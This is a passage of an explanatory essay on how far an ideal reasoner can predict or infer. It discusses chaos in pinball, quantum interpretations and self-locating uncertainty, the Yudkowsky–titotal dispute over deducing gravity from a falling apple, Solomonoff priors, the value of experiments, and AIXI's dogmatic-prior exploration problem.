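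Heninger goes further and concludes from the pinball calculation that an agent cannot plan to perform consistently well if it cannot predict what will happen. Commenters on the LessWrong forum version, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, reject this inference. Heninger explains in the article itself that expert players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. One commenter quotes a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days.

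An agent can also correct errors before they grow. Suppose it can nudge the ball after every bounce and set its path to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows to only about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the agent corrects it again. In this way, the agent can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, with measurements a million times coarser than an atom. According to AI Impacts, this kind of control requires the agent to be able to influence whatever the chaos amplifies and to act faster than the errors grow. A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that the agent soon loses control if it stops intervening.

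Another commenter there objects that an agent could be far better than people without being omniscient. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show that the room for improvement over people depends on the task. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, chess programs have long been better than people, and nobody can plan a pinball shot through more than a few chaotic bounces. According to the same page, though, an artificial player could still win at pinball by reacting faster or avoiding the chaos, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

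The critics seem to be right about skill. Heninger calculated a limit on what an agent can foresee if it launches the ball and then only watches. That limit implies little about how well an agent can play, because skill depends on how much foresight the game requires and how often the agent can act.

### If the laws are deterministic

The bent coin's entropy is 0.881 bits if the agent knows only the bias. But a real coin is a mechanical object, so a toss that is random to one agent can be predictable to another with more information. One of the LessWrong commenters notes that a robot with a high-speed camera could predict a toss that a person could not. If the robot called 99% of flips correctly and knew how reliable it was, it would expect to lose only about 0.08 bits per flip.

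Even in a deterministic world, any agent less capable than Laplace's demon has to measure the details that decide each coin flip. If it cannot, it loses 881 bits over 1,000 flips, just as it would if the flips were truly random. Under determinism, the agent would be ignorant of present details rather than of a future that is still open.

Whether the radioactive source has hidden details of this kind depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. The theory describes a particle by a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. In the simplest deterministic view, every particle has a definite position and momentum, and the wave function only summarises our ignorance of them.

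Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains why that idea fails, using an experiment in which physicists fire atoms at a barrier with two slits and a screen behind it. If each atom went through one slit or the other, its probability of reaching a given point on the screen would be the sum of its probabilities of getting there through each slit. The actual probability can be higher or lower than this sum. Several theorems rule out any account in which all measurable quantities have definite values that measurement merely reveals.

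More elaborate hidden details remain possible. In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and these positions, together with the wave function, determine every measurement result. But under the theory's standard statistical assumption, no observer inside the world can know the positions well enough to predict results more accurately than the Born rule does.

### If every outcome happens

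Hugh Everett's 1957 many-worlds interpretation is deterministic without hidden details. The wave function of the whole universe evolves by a fixed law, and a measurement splits it into branches, one or more for each possible result. After a second in which the radioactive source might have clicked, the box has printed a 1 in some branches and a 0 in others. Wallace argues that the alternatives cannot currently reproduce all the correct predictions of quantum mechanics, though he acknowledges that the many-worlds claim is controversial.

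An agent that knew the law and the complete wave function could calculate every branch and would still learn something by looking at the printout. Carroll and Sebens (2014), in *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, explain why. A measuring device splits into branches in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas human perception takes tens of milliseconds. In the meantime, each branch contains a copy of the agent. The copies are in the same internal state, so they must give the same answer to "Which bit has the box printed?", and some of them will be wrong. A complete description of the universe includes all the copies, so none of them can use it to work out which one it is. Carroll and Sebens call this self-locating uncertainty.

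Such an agent also needs a reason to give a 1 the probability 0.7. If there are just two branches, it is tempting to give each of them 1/2, but experiments agree with the Born rule. Carroll and Sebens derive the rule from the principle that the probability of a result should not depend on what happens elsewhere in the universe. Suppose first that 1 and 0 have equal amplitudes, and that a distant quantum coin is heads in one branch and tails in the other:

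1. The coin could be heads where the bit is 1, or heads where the bit is 0. Changing from one arrangement to the other by acting on the coin leaves the box alone, so P(1) is the same in both.
2. Acting on the box and leaving the coin alone would make the same change, so P(heads) is also the same in both.
3. In one arrangement P(heads) = P(1), and in the other P(heads) = P(0). So P(1) = P(0) = 1/2.

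If a source produces a 1 with probability 0.7, one can divide the branches further until there are ten with equal amplitudes, seven of which contain a 1. Each branch has probability 1/10, so the total probability of a 1 is 0.7.

Critics doubt that the agent's uncertainty can have probabilities at all. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that a probability needs assumptions about how something is selected. For example, the proportion of red marbles in a bag is not the probability of drawing a red one if the person drawing favours red. In the many-worlds picture, all branches occur and nothing selects one of them. *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014) questions whether an observer can meaningfully be uncertain about which branch it is in. This dispute is about how to justify the number 0.7, and it does not affect the argument that identical copies cannot all name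 the right bit.

As *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) notes, before the split every outcome is certain to be observed in some world, so 0.7 cannot be the chance that a 1 occurs at all. The agent arguably knows everything there is to know, since "Which bit will I see?" has no single answer when it will have successors who see each, but it cannot write down a bit in advance that all of them will find correct. If it announces 0.7 every second for 1,000 seconds, its successors in branches with 700 1s will each have lost 881 bits, just as they would have if chance governed the source in a single world.

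## How much observation an ideal reasoner would need

An ideal reasoner cannot do without data, but it might need very little. The best-known argument for this is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which stars across the galaxy brighten or dim, one each second, and people on Earth read the changes as bits. After seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. A second grid arrives ten years later, and physicists conclude that the grids are pictures of moving objects in a world with five dimensions of space. They revise their laws when the third grid shows how the motion changes, and the fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

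Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", a mind far more capable than a human's that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newtonian mechanics higher. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

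Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what a reasoner can learn from data, but argues that they are far above anything people achieve. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If hypotheses with total probability p predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0, the bit eliminates 2p(1 − p) on average, which is never more than 1/2. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it is uncorrelated.

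### Other laws that fit the frames

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, as titotal partly acknowledges, and much of the dispute depends on the difference.

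The frames show at most that the apple accelerates downwards. According to titotal, the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Even a reasoner that thought of such a body could not tell from the video whether its pull weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all.

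Two falling apples would look like evidence against Newton, because they do not visibly approach each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, each accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The post's figure is about ten times too low. In ten seconds each apple would move little more than a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes on it with several billion times as much force as the other apple's gravity. General relativity is even harder to detect. Physicists needed observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the Sun to distinguish it from Newton's theory.

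The post also asks readers how one could deduce general relativity from two pictures, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that include neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. This answers people who argue that apples could not exist without the true laws of physics, since a picture of an apple evidently can exist without them. It also illustrates that a reasoner might be in a simulation whose makers programmed only the simplest rules they needed.

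The trick does not refute Yudkowsky's literal claim, because a hypothesis under consideration may be false. Some commenters added that a rendered apple is still evidence about the world of whoever rendered it, since a reasoner could ask which laws allow beings who make such pictures to exist. That is a fair point about an ideal reasoner, but inferring the laws this way requires assumptions about artists and computers, which the hypothesis must then also describe.

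### Which law is simpler?

If several laws fit equally well, a reasoner with Solomonoff's prior favours the ones with the shortest programs. titotal thinks that this rules out general relativity, since Newton's law takes fewer symbols. A commenter under the post replied that Einstein's equation is short too:

Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν.

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. For weak gravity the equation gives nearly the same force as Newton's law, so observing that force does not favour either theory. The equation is short only in a language that already has symbols for curved geometry. One can dispute which language to use, just as one can dispute which machine to use for Solomonoff's prior.

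titotal asked which law one would program to simulate an apple falling in a room, and answered that F = mg, a constant downward pull on each object, would do. The commenter objected that this confuses two priors. A speed prior favours programs that run quickly, whereas a simplicity prior such as Solomonoff's ignores running time. A physicist who believes general relativity would still use Newton's law to calculate the fall, to save effort. The distinction is correct, but F = mg is shorter as well as faster. General relativity can win on simplicity only when the data include things that F = mg leaves unexplained.

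### Counting the bits

Other commenters defended Yudkowsky by comparing sizes. A picture holds millions of bits, they argued, while the laws of physics might fit into a few thousand. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky had suggested "500 bits, or whatever the size" of the true equations turns out to be, using 500 as a placeholder. According to Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the standard model of particle physics alone has about 20 numbers that physicists can find only by measurement. If each takes 25 bits, they fill all 500 and leave none for the equations. A commenter elsewhere had simulated one part of the model in a few hundred lines of code, and another guessed from this that the whole model would take a few tens of thousands of bits.

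The laws do not mention pixels, however. To predict a video, a hypothesis must also specify that there is a planet, an apple and a camera, where they are, and how light becomes numbers. Hutter shows with an extreme example that this can cost more than the laws. A very short program writes out all the whole numbers in binary, one after another. Its output contains every possible video, so in a sense it describes everything, but it predicts nothing until one specifies where in the output to look, and that takes about as many bits as the video itself. The proper measure is therefore a sum, which *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) writes as

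length(theory) + length(observer localisation).

One defender guessed that linking the laws to the pixels would take about a megabyte. For a webcam with 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, the account looks like this:

| Item | Bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Three frames as received | 22 million | Arithmetic for the assumed camera |
| Three frames after compression | 1 or 2 million | Guess |
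| Known laws of physics | 500 to tens of thousands | Guess |
| Rules linking laws to pixels | 8 million | Guess |
| Information about the apple's acceleration | 5 or 6 | Estimate for the assumed camera |
| Information about whether gravity weakens with distance | 0 | Follows from having only three positions |

The estimate of 5 or 6 bits assumes that a pixel covers a millimetre and that the reasoner can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel. The apple falls about 11 pixels further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. The error in this difference is about a quarter of a pixel, so the reasoner can distinguish about 45 values between 0 and 11. The reasoner cannot test whether the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration.

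A longer video would hardly help a reasoner work out the law of gravity, because the Earth's pull grows by only about one part in six million over a fall of half a metre. This changes the 11-pixel difference by about two millionths of a pixel. In titotal's comparison, a 400-megapixel camera records no more than a cheap one if the room is dark and the lens cap is on.

To see how the costs and the evidence combine, let K(A) be the length of the program for hypothesis A, and let its loss be the total surprise of the data under A, in bits. With Solomonoff's prior,

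log₂(odds of A over B) = K(B) − K(A) + loss(B) − loss(A).

The millions of bits in a video help us choose between A and B only if A and B predict them differently. Suppose A is general relativity with everything needed to apply it to the video, and B replaces the theory of gravity with "everything in view accelerates downwards at the same rate". If A is 500 bits longer and both fit the frames equally well, the odds against A are 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, to 1.

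On these figures, titotal is right that three frames would not make general relativity appreciably probable. The same is true of Newton's law if specifying the unseen planet takes a few hundred bits. Yudkowsky's literal claim can be true only in a weak sense. Solomonoff's prior includes every computable hypothesis from the start, so if a program can calculate general relativity's predictions, an ideal reasoner is already considering the theory before the first frame, and seeing the apple adds almost nothing.

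But Yudkowsky is right that an ideal reasoner might need surprisingly little data if it were the right data. Suppose that 50 independent measurements each agree with general relativity to one part in a thousand, while the rival theory assigns equal probability to every result in the range. Each measurement then provides about 10 bits of evidence for general relativity, so the 50 together make up its 500-bit deficit. A few more would make general relativity more probable than its rival, and all the results would fit in a few lines.

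### From what the data imply to what a mind can infer

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) objects to the picture of a superintelligence that starts with no knowledge. It distinguishes what data imply from what a reasoner could work out from them. If someone has three siblings and mentions only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can infer the sex of the third. Even if three video frames did contain enough information to identify the law of gravity, finding it would take many steps, and a reasoner could skip some of them only if it had knowledge from elsewhere.

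That knowledge can be built in. Machine-learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a system favour some hypotheses before it sees data. The post describes a hypothetical neural network whose random starting values happen to equal those of a fully trained one. It would have all the trained network's abilities without having learned anything. A superintelligence that guessed gravity from three frames would similarly owe much of its success to whatever shaped its starting point. This seems right, although the post gives no lower limit on the number of steps, and Yudkowsky based his ceiling on a reasoner with infinite computing power.

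Commenters on an interview with the computer scientist Michael Littman had earlier disputed whether an intelligent system needs an environment at all. Littman had said that intelligence involves experimenting with the world, and that he doubted introspection could greatly speed it up. One commenter called the need for an environment a fallacy, arguing that building an intelligent agent mostly means finding good computable approximations to Solomonoff induction. The commenter considered this essentially a mathematical problem and thought a virtual world was good enough for testing the approximations.

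A critic answered that one can construct environments in which no agent does better than chance without constant interaction, unless P = NP. Suppose the sealed box prints an enormous logical puzzle with exactly one solution, and its next thousand bits spell out that solution in code. A logically omniscient agent needs no further data. A bounded agent cannot find the solution in time, but if pressing a button makes the box reveal it, the agent can quickly check it and predict the rest. Observation here replaces calculation. If P = NP, the agent could find the solution quickly by itself. (To defeat an agent reliably, the box needs puzzles that are hard on average, which P ≠ NP alone does not guarantee.)

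The defender replied that this was ordinary learning, which Solomonoff's theory covers. But the theory covers it by ignoring how much computation learning requires, and the critic's example depends on that. The defender had also conceded a good deal by relying on virtual worlds, since these are environments too. An agent in a virtual world might learn how to learn, but it would not find out which seed is in a real box.

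### Choosing what to observe

Watching an apple fall reveals little about why it falls, but a well-designed experiment can reveal much more. titotal gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who measured the gravitational attraction between metal balls in the 1790s. He used a very heavy ball, a sensitive balance that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure that kept out the wind, so leaving a camera running would not produce such data.

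An experiment can separate hypotheses that no amount of passive data could. Suppose the sealed box has a lamp that is lit half the time, at random, and the box prints a 1 exactly when the lamp is lit. The lamp may trigger the printer, or a hidden switch may control both. The two hypotheses give every record of lamp and bits the same probability, so watching never changes the odds between them. Now suppose the agent lights the lamp itself, at times it chooses. A 1 will follow every time if the lamp triggers the printer, but only half the time if the hidden switch still controls it. Ten 1s in ten trials would multiply the odds in favour of the lamp by 1,024, while a single 0 would rule out that hypothesis.

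For most of Yudkowsky's story, the people in it can only watch. Their first equations leave much of the physics undetermined, and after thousands of years they still do not know it fully. They learn more once they can send signals back.

### When exploring looks too dangerous

An agent that can experiment may still choose not to. AIXI learns to predict the results of what it does, but generally not of what it never tries. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this can go. They take any computable policy, meaning a rule that selects an action after every possible history, and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small positive number:

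1. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which covers all computable environments.
2. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy. After any deviation, ν pays 0 forever.
3. They give ν the weight 1/2 and ξ the weight ε/2.

The result, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. While the agent obeys the policy, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent obeys for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

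Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the left one always gives a reward of 0.1. The agent considers two hypotheses about the right button: it gives a reward of 1 every time, or one press ends all rewards forever. With ε = 0.05, the agent assigns the second hypothesis a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95%. Switching to the right button has an expected reward of about 0.048 per press, so the agent presses left forever. If the right button is safe, the agent never learns this and gets only a tenth of the reward it could have had.

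For prediction, an unlucky choice of universal machine does limited harm, because data eventually outweigh the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such guarantee exists for AIXI's actions. According to Meulemans and colleagues, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, but bad priors disprove this. The dogmatic prior is contrived, but Leike and colleagues find the same problem in any environment where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss.

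One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while. In the example, it draws the safe hypothesis about 5% of the time and then presses the right button. If the button gives a reward, that refutes the fear, and the agent presses it from then on. Leike and colleagues report that this randomness makes the agent explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as any agent could from its current position.

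The drawback is that the agent explores whether or not the danger is real. There is a 99% chance that it will press the right button within 100 draws, even though it considers each press a bad bet. If the button does end all payments, the agent can earn nothing after one press. It still counts as asymptotically optimal from then on, because no other action would earn more.
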